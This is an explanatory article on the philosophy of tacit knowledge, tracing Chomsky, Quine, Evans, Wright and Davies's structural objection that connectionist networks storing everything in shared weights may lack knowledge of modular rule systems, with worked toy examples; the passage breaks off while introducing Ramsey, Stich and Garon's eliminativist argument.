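# Connectionist networks and tacit knowledge of modular theories: Davies's structural objection

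## What do tacit knowledge, modular theory and connectionist network mean?

In the philosophy of language and cognitive science, tacit knowledge is knowledge of rules that a person relies on but cannot state. A connectionist network is a computing system of many simple, linked units that acquires its abilities through training, without anyone writing rules into it. In 1989, the British philosopher Martin Davies argued that a typical connectionist network cannot have tacit knowledge of a theory made of separable rules. His argument rests on an account of tacit knowledge that grew out of a dispute about grammar.

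### Grammar that speakers cannot state

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized a generative grammar". A generative grammar is a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structure to each sentence. The structure determines, for instance, whether "old" in "old men and women" describes only the men or both. Chomsky did not assume that speakers are aware of the rules, or even can become aware of them, and he thought that speakers' reports about their own speech may well be wrong. He compared the linguist to someone who studies vision, who wants to explain what people see and the mechanisms that let them see it, and treats their remarks about seeing only as evidence.

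The reason to credit speakers with rules is that they can use and understand an unlimited number of sentences that nobody has uttered before. A finite set of rules could make this possible if the rules apply repeatedly to their own outputs, whereas a memorised list could not. Chomsky described this with a phrase borrowed from the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, saying that language "makes infinite use of finite means".

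Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence. Chomsky therefore separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, and offered the grammar as a description of competence only. He warned that it is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. If a grammar derives a sentence in five steps, nothing follows about how a person produces it. Yet he also expected any reasonable model of language use to contain the grammar as a basic component. It is therefore rather unclear what a claim about somebody's grammar implies about the machinery in that person's head, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

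Philosophers also disliked the word "knowledge". Chomsky used to credit children with innate knowledge of universal grammar, the principles common to all human languages. According to a writer in The New York Review of Books, when critics asked whether this was properly knowledge, he told them with some irritation to call it something else, and offered "cognize". If the history in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge* (Collins, 2022) is right, Chomsky conceded little by changing the verb, because linguists in this tradition had always used "knowledge" only as a label for the phenomena they wanted to explain. On this reading, they never claimed that speakers hold beliefs about grammar, or that grammar is a skill.

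### Conforming to a rule, storing it, knowing it tacitly

A cyclist who rounds a corner moves as a complicated set of equations in physics describes, but she need not know the equations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to raise the obvious doubt about Chomsky, which is that the rules of English may merely describe what English speakers do. The cyclist certainly conforms to a rule, meaning that her behaviour fits the rule, whatever produces it. But conformity doesn't require knowledge, since even stones conform to the law of falling bodies.

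At the other extreme, a system may store a rule explicitly. A payroll program can contain a line that sets the tax rate at 20 per cent, which another part of the program looks up whenever it calculates a wage. A student of German may recite to herself that the verb goes last in a subordinate clause and then put it there. Both the program and the student have a formulation of the rule, and their behaviour depends on consulting it.

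Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between merely conforming to it and storing it explicitly. The rule must correspond to something in the system that helps cause the behaviour, but the system need not contain a formulation of the rule. In Davies's version, which is the one used from here on, a system has tacit knowledge of a theory when its causal structure mirrors the way the theory derives its results.

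Writers use "tacit" in different senses, which causes confusion. According to Robert Matthews, a philosopher quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the received view is that a speaker has an explicit internal representation of the grammar and uses it to talk and understand. People who hold that view still call the knowledge tacit because the speaker can't consciously access or report it. Davies instead uses "tacit" to describe how the rule exists in the system, so a fully written-out grammar would count as explicit even if the speaker had no conscious access to it.

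A second usage is better known outside philosophy. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell", and his standard examples are skills and recognition. A person can pick out one face among a million and be unable to say how. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle or swim without being able to tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, develops this idea into an account of tacit knowledge as practical knowledge tied to particular situations. Polanyi asks what a practised person knows that cannot be put into words. Chomsky's rules differ because a linguist can state them, even though the speaker cannot. Someone could accept Polanyi's account of cycling and still deny that the cyclist tacitly knows any equations.

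### Quine's challenge

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the American philosopher W. V. Quine distinguishes between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, and Quine adds that guiding is "a matter of cause and effect". He accepted both notions but distrusted the idea of an intermediate one.

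Quine illustrates the difference between fitting a grammar and being guided by it with a parable. Boys in one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys in another learn it from a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they define the same infinite set of strings as sentences of English. (Quine admits that the real ones fall short of this.) The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only those who learned it. Both also fit native speakers of English, though on Quine's view neither guides them.

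Chomsky's position also requires that one grammar be right for native speakers and an equivalent one wrong, although they can state neither. Quine accepts that speakers have some unconscious habit for building sentences, since nobody learns each sentence separately. He objects to the claim that they favour one set of rules over another that yields all the same sentences. He also considers the reply that the rivals are bound to be so clumsy that only one serious candidate remains. In that case, he argues, the linguist could go back to writing the simplest grammar that yields the right sentences, and talk of a grammar in the speaker's mind would add nothing. The claim that speakers favour one grammar has content only where there are several manageable ones, and experience with axiom systems in mathematics suggests that there often are.

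Judgements about which strings are sentences cannot decide between equivalent grammars, because equivalent grammars agree on every string. Quine takes a sentence "ABC" that one grammar divides into "AB" and "C" and another into "A" and "BC". He thinks asking speakers which division is real won't help, because linguists have not yet explained what the question means. But he allows that speakers' dispositions could provide evidence, if speakers make or accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences from it, that go naturally with one grammar and not the other.

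Quine is therefore asking for criteria, and he says explicitly that a good enough one might convince him. He and Chomsky are closer on evidence than their tone suggests. Chomsky also accepts that observed speech and dispositions to respond can be evidence about a speaker's grammar, and denies only that they are the subject matter of linguistics. The real gap is that in 1965 Chomsky had not said what makes one grammar, rather than an equivalent one, the speaker's own. Davies looks for the answer in the causes of the speaker's behaviour. Whether any such answer succeeds is still disputed. Balcarras argues in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar* that if knowing a grammar consists in being in a computational state with a certain function, then anyone who meets the conditions for knowing one grammar also meets them for many others that conflict with it.

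### A modular theory

Grammars are large, so a smaller theory will serve as an example. English has eight words for the tens from "twenty" to "ninety" and nine for the numbers from "one" to "nine". Together they form 72 compound numerals, such as "forty-three". A theory of what these numerals stand for could have eighteen rules: one for each of the seventeen words ("forty" stands for 40, "three" stands for 3) and one for adding the two values. Three of these rules together imply that "forty-three" stands for 43.

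This theory is modular because it has separable parts, each of which contributes to many of the theory's consequences. The rule for "forty" helps fix the values of nine numerals, and the rule for "three" helps fix the values of eight. Without the rule for "forty", the theory would not give a value for any of those nine.

Someone could also write the theory as a list of 72 entries, one for each numeral. The list has the same consequences but a different structure, since deleting an entry affects only one numeral. A child who gives the right value for all 72 numerals conforms to both theories, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether the child tacitly knows the modular one. This is Quine's problem again on a small scale. A natural language has no limit on the number of its sentences, so a theory of it can't be a bare list, but we would still have to choose among different sets of rules.

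Philosophers often discuss tacit knowledge of meaning as well as grammar. Theories of meaning in the style of the American philosopher Donald Davidson have the same structure as the numeral theory. Their axioms give the meanings of words, and the meanings of whole sentences follow as theorems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises Quine's difficulty for these theories too. If many sets of axioms yield the same theorems, it is unclear which set English speakers know.

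### A connectionist network

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* (2002), the units of such a network are rough counterparts of neurons, and its weights, numbers that measure the strength of the connections between units, model the effect of the synapses that link neurons. These networks attracted wide interest in the 1980s, partly because they seemed not to need the explicit symbols and logical inference that most artificial intelligence research then used.

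At any moment each unit has a level of activity, which is also a number. It passes a signal along its connections to other units, and the weight on each connection scales the signal. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. Suppose a unit receives signals from two others, with activities of 1 and 0.5, over connections with weights of 0.8 and −0.4. Its total input is (0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6. The unit then converts this total into its own activity with a fixed formula. A common one converts any total into a number between 0 and 1, and turns 0.6 into about 0.65.

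An activation pattern is the set of activity levels across a group of units at a given moment. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes information processing in its model as the formation of such patterns through the units' effects on one another.

Most networks have their units in layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes input units, which receive the information, output units, where the result appears, and hidden units in between. A network for the numerals might have an input unit for each letter of the alphabet in each of twelve positions, seven for the tens word and five for the word after it, which makes 312 input units. It might also have twenty hidden units, and seventeen output units for the digits of the answer. If every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden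 unit to every output unit, the network has 6,580 weights. Given "forty-three", it should activate only two output units, the one for 4 in the tens place and the one for 3 in the units place.

At first the network will not do this, because its weights start out as random numbers. Training changes them in small steps. The trainer presents a numeral, lets the activity run through to the output and compares the result with the correct answer. A procedure then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. In the example of the single unit, suppose that the correct activity was 1 and the unit reached only 0.65. Both weights go up a little, the first by twice as much as the second, because the signal over the first connection was twice as strong. Nobody supplies a correct activity for the hidden units, so the procedure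 passes the error backwards through the connections to work out each hidden unit's share. The trainer then presents the next numeral, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

The hidden layer made the newer learning procedures exciting. Hinton (1989) explains that older procedures could only form simple associations between representations the designer had specified, whereas the newer ones could discover useful internal representations. In the numeral network, the designer decides what the input and output units stand for, but training determines what the twenty hidden units respond to, and the designer has to find that out afterwards.

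Units can represent things in two broad ways. In the simpler one, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, each thing has its own unit. They note that this is attractive because the structure of the network "mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains", so an observer can read one off the other. A distributed representation lacks this correspondence. Touretzky and Hinton explain that a symbol is then a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many different symbols. The same units can be local for one kind of thing and distributed for another. The input units of the numeral network are local for letters but distributed for words, because "forty" is a pattern over five units, three of which it shares with "fifty".

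A network can still store rules. Touretzky and Hinton built one that interprets explicit if-then rules, using distributed representations for both the symbols and the rules. They designed it to do this, however, and they remark that symbols are harder to handle with distributed representations than with one unit for each symbol. The philosophical question arises for ordinary networks, which learn from examples and are not designed to hold rules.

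Suppose the numeral network is trained on sixty of the numerals and then gets all 72 right, including the twelve left out of training. It conforms to the modular theory but does not store the theory explicitly. It contains only 6,580 numbers and the activity they produce, and no part of it looks up a rule for "forty". Each step of training on "forty-three" adjusted weights that "forty-seven", "fifty-three" and many other numerals also use, so what the network has learned about one word is stored in the same weights as what it has learned about the rest. The theory, however, has eighteen separate rules. Can a system that stores what it learns in one shared set of weights tacitly know a theory made of separate rules?

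## What makes a system know one theory rather than an equivalent one?

Whether a network can tacitly know separate rules depends on what it takes for any system to know those rules rather than a list that gives the same results. Davies took his answer from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who used an invented language small enough to describe in full. Evans's paper, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981, reprinted in Bermúdez's *Philosophy of Psychology*), was a reply to the philosopher Crispin Wright. Wright had asked why a theory of meaning should show how a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts.

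If the only task is to state in English what each English sentence means, the single formula "'S' is true if and only if S" is enough. It gives a correct result for every sentence put in place of S, and it contains nothing about individual words. Anyone who wants a theory with more structure must therefore be making a claim about speakers. Wright considered the weak claim that speakers behave as people would who deliberately followed the theory. But following a theory of meaning is just getting the meanings of whole sentences right, so on this claim speakers would tacitly know every theory that gives the right meanings, whatever its structure. The weak claim requires only what this report calls conformity. Evans wanted a stronger claim that would favour one theory over its equivalents.

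### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence is one predicate followed by one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy. Evans kept the language finite partly because he thought Chomsky's writings had led people to equate the creativity of language use with an unlimited stock of sentences. But a speaker who understands a sentence she has never encountered is creative in the relevant sense, even if the language has only 100 sentences.

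One theory of this language has 100 axioms, which are statements that the theory assumes and does not derive. Each axiom gives the meaning of one sentence. Davies calls a theory like this listiform. He calls a theory articulated if it derives many results from a few shared axioms, and Evans's articulated theory has twenty-one. Ten axioms say what the names denote, ten say what the predicates are true of, and the last says how a name and a predicate combine. "Fa" then gets its meaning in three steps:

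1. A predicate followed by a name makes a true sentence if and only if whatever the name denotes satisfies the predicate. So "Fa" is true if and only if the object denoted by "a" satisfies "F".
2. "a" denotes John. So "Fa" is true if and only if John satisfies "F".
3. An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

The derivation for "Fb" differs only at step 2, where the axiom that "b" denotes Harry replaces the one about John. Both derivations use the axiom for "F", and "Fa" and "Ga" share the axiom for "a". Each word's axiom contributes to ten derivations, and the combining axiom contributes to all 100. In the listiform theory, each derivation is a single line, and no two share an axiom.

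### One state for each word

The difference between knowing the list and knowing the articulated theory has to lie in the speaker's present condition. One proposal instead distinguishes them by how the speaker learned the language. On this proposal, someone who had to learn all 100 sentences individually would know the list, and someone who understood "Kc" after meeting "K" and "c" in other sentences would know the articulated theory. Evans thought this contained the essence of the answer but would not do as it stood, because the list also includes an axiom for "Kc", so a speaker who knew the list would understand "Kc" too.

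Evans proposed that to know a theory tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. For the list this is simple, since the speaker needs 100 separate dispositions, each to judge that one sentence has a certain meaning. The articulated theory is harder because nobody makes judgements about "a" in isolation. Evans's definition runs roughly as follows. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if she has a disposition such that, for any predicate and any property:

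- if she tacitly knows that the predicate applies to exactly the things with that property,
- and she hears the predicate coupled with "a",
- then she will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John has that property.

The definition for "F" has the same form, with names and objects in place of predicates and properties. So every judgement about a sentence exercises two dispositions together, and neither is ever exercised alone.

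As stated, the definitions could describe mere regularities, which a speaker who had memorised the list would also show. Evans therefore insisted on dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense. Being disposed to do something in certain circumstances means having a state that, together with those circumstances, causes one to do it every time. A speaker who tacitly knows the articulated theory must then have twenty such states. Two of them help to cause her response to any given sentence, and each helps to cause her responses to ten sentences.

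Evans drew two diagrams to show the contrast. In both, a device that analyses speech is connected to the speaker's store of knowledge about John. The diagram for the list, if drawn in full, would have ten independent connections between the device and the store, one for each sentence about John. The diagram for the articulated theory has only one connection, which is used for both "Fa" and "Ga".

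### Wright's criticism

On Evans's account, observers could find out which diagram is right from a complete account of the speaker's brain. Until they have one, they can use evidence about how speakers acquire and lose sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, agreed that such findings would be highly significant. But he thought Evans was wrong to treat neurophysiology as the final authority, because the evidence of acquisition and loss would itself determine which theory of the brain we accepted.

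Wright's main objection was that the findings would not support the articulated theory. We could add to the list of 100 meanings the claim that, for each word, some single state of the speaker's brain helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing that word. The expanded list would capture both the meanings and the causes without including the axiom that "a" denotes John. Wright therefore asked why we should use axioms about meaning if the aim is to describe causal structure.

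The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) summarises the philosopher Alexander Miller's reply that if we judge a theory by whether it yields the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms look like. This seems fair, but it doesn't quite answer Wright, whose expanded list also yields the right meanings. A better reply is probably that "some single state" is an incomplete description of what the speaker has. Her state for "a" contributes the same thing to all ten sentences, namely that they are about John, and the axiom records this contribution. In any case, Wright's objection is about how to describe the structure, so he and Evans could agree that a speaker either has or lacks a common cause behind the ten sentences.

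Wright also noticed that Evans's theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans required only twenty states. No state corresponds to the axiom for combining names and predicates. A speaker who has the twenty dispositions already understands every combination, so that axiom seems unnecessary on Evans's account. Yet without it, nobody can derive anything from the other twenty.

Wright also worried that the definitions are circular. To understand what it is to know tacitly what "a" denotes, we must already understand what it is to know tacitly what predicates apply to, and vice versa. He granted that this might be harmless, since we ordinarily explain the understanding of words in much the same way. But he still expected an account of a disposition to specify independently what it disposes someone to do and when.

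Finally, he pointed out that philosophers who construct theories of meaning rarely look at data about learning and loss, and tend to use the categories of name and predicate largely as the logician Gottlob Frege left them. If Evans was right about the project, they should have waited for the data. This is a reasonable complaint about how philosophers work, but it is no reason to think Evans's account of tacit knowledge is false.

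### Davies's version: shared axioms and shared causes

Davies replied on Evans's behalf in the journal *Mind* in 1987. Heal (1994) called the result the best account of tacit knowledge of a theory then available. Davies's requirement, often called the mirror constraint, compares the pattern of derivations in the theory with the pattern of causes in the speaker. Wherever derivations share an axiom, the speaker's transitions from hearing the sentences to judging what they mean must share a cause, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Since the derivations for "Fa" and "Fb" share the axiom for "F", a speaker who tacitly knows the articulated theory must have one state or mechanism that helps to produce both judgements, along with the other eight judgements about baldness.

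This formulation avoids Wright's circle. It refers to derivations, whole sentences and the causes of judgements about those sentences, so we can understand tacit knowledge of "a" without first understanding tacit knowledge of "F".

If the requirement only demanded a common cause wherever a theory has a shared axiom, every competent speaker would count as knowing the listiform theory, which has no shared axioms. So it must also demand that someone who knows only the list lack common causes corresponding to the separate words. She can still have other common causes, such as the hearing she uses for all 100 sentences. The relevant cause has to be specific to a group of sentences and account for what their meanings have in common.

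### Two readers

When Davies turned to connectionism in 1989, he used a second example, about reading aloud. Five possible first letters, five middle letters and five last letters make 125 three-letter strings. Fifteen rules link letters to sounds. Each string uses three of the rules, and each rule applies to 25 strings. If "bat" is one of the strings, its pronunciation follows from the rules for an initial "b", a middle "a" and a final "t". It shares the first two rules with "bad".

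Davies imagined two readers who pronounce all 125 strings correctly. Syst, short for "systematic", has a causal structure that matches the fifteen rules. List has 125 separate pieces of knowledge, one for each string. As long as nothing goes wrong, a listener can't tell them apart.

Suppose each of them forgets one item. If Syst loses the rule for an initial "b", she can no longer read the 25 strings that begin with it, but she can still read the other 100. If List loses "bat", she can still read the other 124. If each forgets two items, List loses two strings. Syst loses 50 if both rules concern the same position, or 45 if they concern different positions, because five strings contain both letters.

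Syst and List also learn at different rates. Five well-chosen strings contain all fifteen letters in their places, so Syst could in principle learn from those five and then read the other 120 without help, provided she already assumes that sounds come in the same order as letters. List would need lessons on all 125. However, evidence from learning is weaker than it looks, because someone who first worked out the readings by rule, as Syst did, may now read from memory, as List does.

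Revision is another test. Suppose both readers move to a town where people pronounce the middle "a" differently, and each hears a local say "bat". If Syst adjusts her rule, her pronunciation of 25 strings changes, including 24 that she has not heard anyone in the town say, while List changes only "bat".

These tests largely meet Quine's challenge to say what, among a speaker's dispositions, could favour one set of rules over another with the same results. Syst and List agree about every string, but they are disposed to respond differently to injury, new examples and correction. The same approach applies to Quine's string "ABC", which equivalent grammars divide differently. If something in the speaker treats "AB" as a unit, damage to it should affect "ABC" and "ABD" together, but not other strings that contain "BC".

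Comparing causal structures can't tell us which of two theories a system knows if the theories differ in content but have the same pattern of shared axioms. A rival to the numeral theory, for example, could say that "forty" stands for 4 and "three" for 0.3, with a last rule that adds them and multiplies by ten. It would also have eighteen rules, and they would contribute to exactly the same numerals. But a critic who doubts that a network has any separable rules doesn't need to settle which theory it knows, because a system without that structure knows neither.

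### When the pattern of loss is misleading

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts a case Davies himself found, in which a speaker loses sentences in the articulated pattern and still knows only a list. In this case, a speaker of Evans's language stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two kinds of nutrient to survive. We can suppose that one kind arrives along the rows and the other down the columns, that the sentences with "a" all lie in one row, and that the sentences with "F" all lie in one column. If the supply to the "a" row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John at once.

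The case satisfies Evans's criterion if we just count causes, since there are twenty supply lines, each sentence depends on two of them, and each line sustains ten sentences. But the speaker has only the list in memory. According to Davies, the problem is that this causal structure is not sensitive to the information in the cells, because a supply line keeps its cells alive whatever meanings they hold.

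Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" denotes Jim, not John. If she has a single state for "a", changing it changes her understanding of all ten sentences. In the grid, no change to the nutrients could have this effect, so she has to rewrite ten cells. Davies therefore treated revision as a closer test of tacit knowledge than loss.

The blog post's objection is that revision is only another causal pattern, so someone could presumably invent a new version of the nutrient story to fit it. One such version adds a device to the grid that detects when the speaker corrects one cell and makes the matching correction in the rest of its row. She then revises her understanding exactly as if she had one rule for "a". A defender of Davies can answer that the device does nothing when she hears "Fa". She still understands the sentence by consulting one cell, and that cell plays no part in her understanding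 of "Ga". On this answer, patterns of loss and revision are evidence for tacit knowledge, while the requirement itself concerns the causes that operate each time she understands a sentence.

The blog post also makes the deeper complaint that Davies has no full account of what makes a causal process a matter of information. The appeal to revision excludes cases that most of us would agree to exclude, but it doesn't explain why a state that governs ten sentences in the right way thereby carries the information that "a" denotes John.

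### The five per cent difference

The title of Davies's 1987 paper asks whether a five per cent difference can matter. Evans's theory has twenty-one axioms, including a separate one for combining names with predicates. A theory with twenty axioms can build the combination into the predicates instead. In Evans's theory, the axiom for "F" is that an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. In the smaller theory, it is that a sentence coupling a name with "F" is true if and only if the object denoted by the name is bald. Ten predicate axioms of this kind and the ten axioms for names yield all 100 meanings without the separate axiom.

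Forgetting a word can't distinguish these two theories, since a speaker who forgets "F" loses the same ten sentences either way. But the derivations for "Fa" and "Gb" share the combining axiom in the larger theory and share nothing in the smaller one. By Davies's requirement, a speaker who tacitly knows the larger theory must have a cause that helps to produce all 100 judgements, and a speaker who tacitly knows only the smaller one must have no such cause.

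Revision could also reveal which theory a speaker knows here. Suppose the community adopted a new convention, under which coupling a name with a predicate says that the named thing lacks the property, so that "Fa" means that John is not bald. A speaker with a single state for combination could make one change and understand all 100 sentences in the new way, but a speaker who knows the smaller theory would have to change what she knows about each of the ten predicates.

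This gives the combining axiom a role, which Wright could not find for it. It also suggests that Evans's twenty states fit the smaller theory better than the one he wrote down. The difference is slight in a toy language, but the same choice arises for any theory that has both particular rules and a general way of combining them. In the numeral theory, for example, a child might have one mechanism for adding to all the tens, or a separate one for each of "twenty", "thirty" and the rest.

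### Structure without stored rules

A system need not contain a formulation of its rules to know them tacitly. Suppose a reading machine has fifteen components, each of which reacts to one letter in one position and triggers one sound. One component produces the right sound whenever a "b" comes first, although no sentence or table in the machine states that rule. If an engineer removes that component, the machine fails on 25 strings, and if the engineer adjusts it to trigger another sound, the machine pronounces those strings differently. The processor therefore has the right structure, which is enough for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

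Storing the rules explicitly would not guarantee that structure. Another machine could hold all fifteen rules in memory, use them once to fill in a table of 125 pronunciations, and read only from the table after that. It would contain the rules but read words the way List does, because the entry for "bat" plays no part in reading "bad".

Davies describes tacit knowledge at what Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, called "level 1.5". The name refers to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation for systems that process information. At level 1 we state which function the system computes, that is, which output goes with each input. At level 2 we give the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure for computing that function. At level 3 we describe the physical machinery. Peacocke thought an important level lies between the first two, where we state the information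 the algorithm draws on.

Syst and List show why the extra level is useful. They compute the same function, so they do not differ at level 1. A description at level 2 would distinguish them, but it would also distinguish readers who seem to know the same thing. For example, one reader might apply her rules from left to right, while another might deal with all three letters at once. Their algorithms differ, but both draw on the same fifteen rules, so they are alike at level 1.5 and both differ from List.

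Wright also compared the theorist of meaning to a programmer, but he drew a looser conclusion. To explain how homing pigeons find their way, he suggested, we would first write a program that could guide a device home using what a pigeon can sense, which we can do without empirical research. We would then try to discover how real pigeons embody the program, without having to suppose that they believe any of it. Wright saw no general reason why each item of information in the program should correspond to a distinct state of the pigeon's brain, and he admitted that philosophers badly needed an account of what it is to "embody" information.

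Davies's requirement is one way to provide that account, and it is stricter than Wright's proposal. If a system could embody fifteen rules without a common cause for each, a network that stores everything in shared weights might do so too. Davies requires the network to have a common cause that helps produce the pronunciation of all 25 strings that begin with "b", and a different one for each of the other fourteen rules.

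## Does storing everything in the same weights rule out separate pieces of knowledge?

Storing everything in the same weights does not by itself prevent a network from meeting Davies's requirement. The requirement is about what causes the system's responses, and a system can have separate causes without storing them in separate places. So Davies can't conclude that a trained network lacks tacit knowledge of a theory made of separate rules just because it keeps what it has learned about every word in one set of weights, with no separate item for each rule. He ends up close to the conclusion that no ordinary network can meet the requirement, but he needs a longer argument to get there.

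### Four words in four weights

A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It has four input units and one output unit that keeps a running total. Each of the four words it handles is a pattern over all four input units. When a word arrives, the network multiplies each input unit's activity by its weight and adds the results to the total. The weights are 25, 20, −3.5 and −1.5.

| Word | Activity of the four input units | Adds to the total | Adds after every weight goes up by 5 |
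|---|---|---|---|
| forty | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 60 |
| fifty | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 50 | 50 |
| three | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3 | 3 |
| seven | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 7 | 7 |

Given "forty" and then "three", the network outputs 43. Every weight contributes to every answer, so no weight is used only for one word. Yet raising all four weights by 5 changes only the value of "forty", because the extra fives cancel out for the other three words. The answer for "forty-three" becomes 63 and the answer for "forty-seven" becomes 67, while those for "fifty-three" and "fifty-seven" don't change.

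So in this network, the sum of the four weights corresponds to the rule for "forty", and the sum of the first two weights minus the sum of the last two corresponds to the rule for "fifty". Four numbers can fix four independent quantities, even though each quantity depends on all four numbers. The patterns here are hand-picked to make the fives cancel, and a trained network with hidden units may not divide so neatly into separate rules. But the example shows that shared weights don't rule out separate rules.

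### Modular at one level and not at another

Davies takes the idea of a modular theory and applies it at several levels of description. For the numerals, the levels are roughly these:

- **The theory of the task.** The eighteen rules are separable, and each contributes to many of the 72 results.
- **The processing.** This is the sequence of causes that leads from a numeral to its value. It is modular if one state or mechanism does the work of each rule.
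- **The network of units and weights.** It is modular if each rule has units or weights of its own.
- **The physical brain.** It is modular if each rule has its own patch of tissue.

Davies treats the network as a level between the processing and the brain, since units are only rough counterparts of neurons. His requirement for tacit knowledge is about how the theory compares with the processing. The quick argument starts from a fact about the network, so it works only if whatever is separate in the processing must also be separate in the network. The four-weight example is a counterexample to that assumption.

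### What brain damage can show

Psychologists who study brain injury are familiar with a similar gap between processing and the brain. Some of their most valued evidence comes from double dissociations, in which one patient does well on one task and badly on another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) describes two patients with memory impairments. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM formed no lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, but his ability to learn new material for the long term was normal.

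HM's case alone would not show that the two kinds of memory have separate components, since long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. That was the dominant theory in the 1960s, and it implied that nobody could have KF's pattern of impairment. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible. Together, the two patients made it much more plausible that each kind of memory has at least some components of its own.

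Suppose the two sets of machinery had occupied the same tissue. Almost any injury would have damaged both, and psychologists might never have met a patient like HM or KF. The components would still have been separate in the processing. Davies makes this point about abilities that patients lose together, which may depend on distinct components that are just close together in the brain. It's hard to see why we could infer a single component from overlapping weights if neurologists can't infer one from overlapping tissue.

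The reverse inference, from a double dissociation to separate modules, is also unsafe. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) reported a network that learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning without being given a module for either concrete or abstract words. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that the network's concrete words had more features of meaning than its abstract words. The concrete words therefore made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and relied less on the feed-forward connections, which carry activity onwards from the spelling. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words.

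Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations even in a network with a single mechanism. They attributed these to ordinary variation in performance, since in a large enough set of cases a few at the extremes will look like opposite impairments. Davies quotes a simpler example from Shallice. One patient may see well at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another may show the reverse, but it makes little sense to conclude that vision has a module for 9 degrees.

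Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules only when they are the best explanation of it. It can favor one theory over another, but the pattern of damage doesn't logically prove which components exist. The same caution applies to damaging a network. If a lesion removes one letter-sound rule and spares the rest, that is evidence of a separate mechanism, but not proof. If every lesion harms all the rules a little, the rules may still be separate in the network's processing.

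### Separate faculties and separate rules

Connectionism can accommodate separate large faculties, such as short-term and long-term memory. One network could read words aloud while another assigned values to numerals. Each would have its own weights, so damage to one would not affect the other. At this coarse level, the whole system is modular in its theory, its processing and its networks, and also in its tissue if the networks occupy different parts of the brain.

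At the fine grain, however, the reading network's rules for an initial "b" and an initial "d" have to share the same weights. An engineer could build fifteen small networks, one for each rule, and join them up. But that would be the fifteen-component reading machine again, built from units, and it would give up the shared storage that Davies regards as connectionism's characteristic departure from modularity. His argument is about the fine grain, so even good evidence that the brain has separate systems for reading and arithmetic doesn't answer it.

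### Connectionism with and without content

It is tempting to conclude something more drastic from the shared weights, which is that nothing in a network represents anything and that psychologists should stop talking about content. (The content of a state is what it represents, for instance that "forty" stands for 40.) Davies treats this as an independent choice. A person can accept or reject connectionism, and can also accept or reject explanations that appeal to content, which makes four positions. Each has had a defender, or someone close to it:

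| | Keep content | Reject content |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept connectionism** | Paul Smolensky, who interprets patterns of activity across a network's units as representations | Paul Churchland, who expected theories of this kind to do away with beliefs |
| **Reject connectionism** | Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who think the mind works on sentence-like symbols with meanings | Stephen Stich in 1983, who proposed a psychology of symbols that ignores what they mean |

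Since the choices are independent, someone can agree with Davies that a network lacks separable rules and still hold that it represents numbers or words. The network might represent "forty" as 40 every time, but through a slightly different process in each numeral.

### A network that stores sixteen facts

Stich later co-wrote the best-known attempt to connect the two choices. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if networks of a certain kind are the right theory of human memory, beliefs do not exist. They did not claim that these networks are the right theory, and they expected some readers to treat the argument as a reason to reject connectionism.

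Their target is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They claim that it assumes "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs have contents, help to cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

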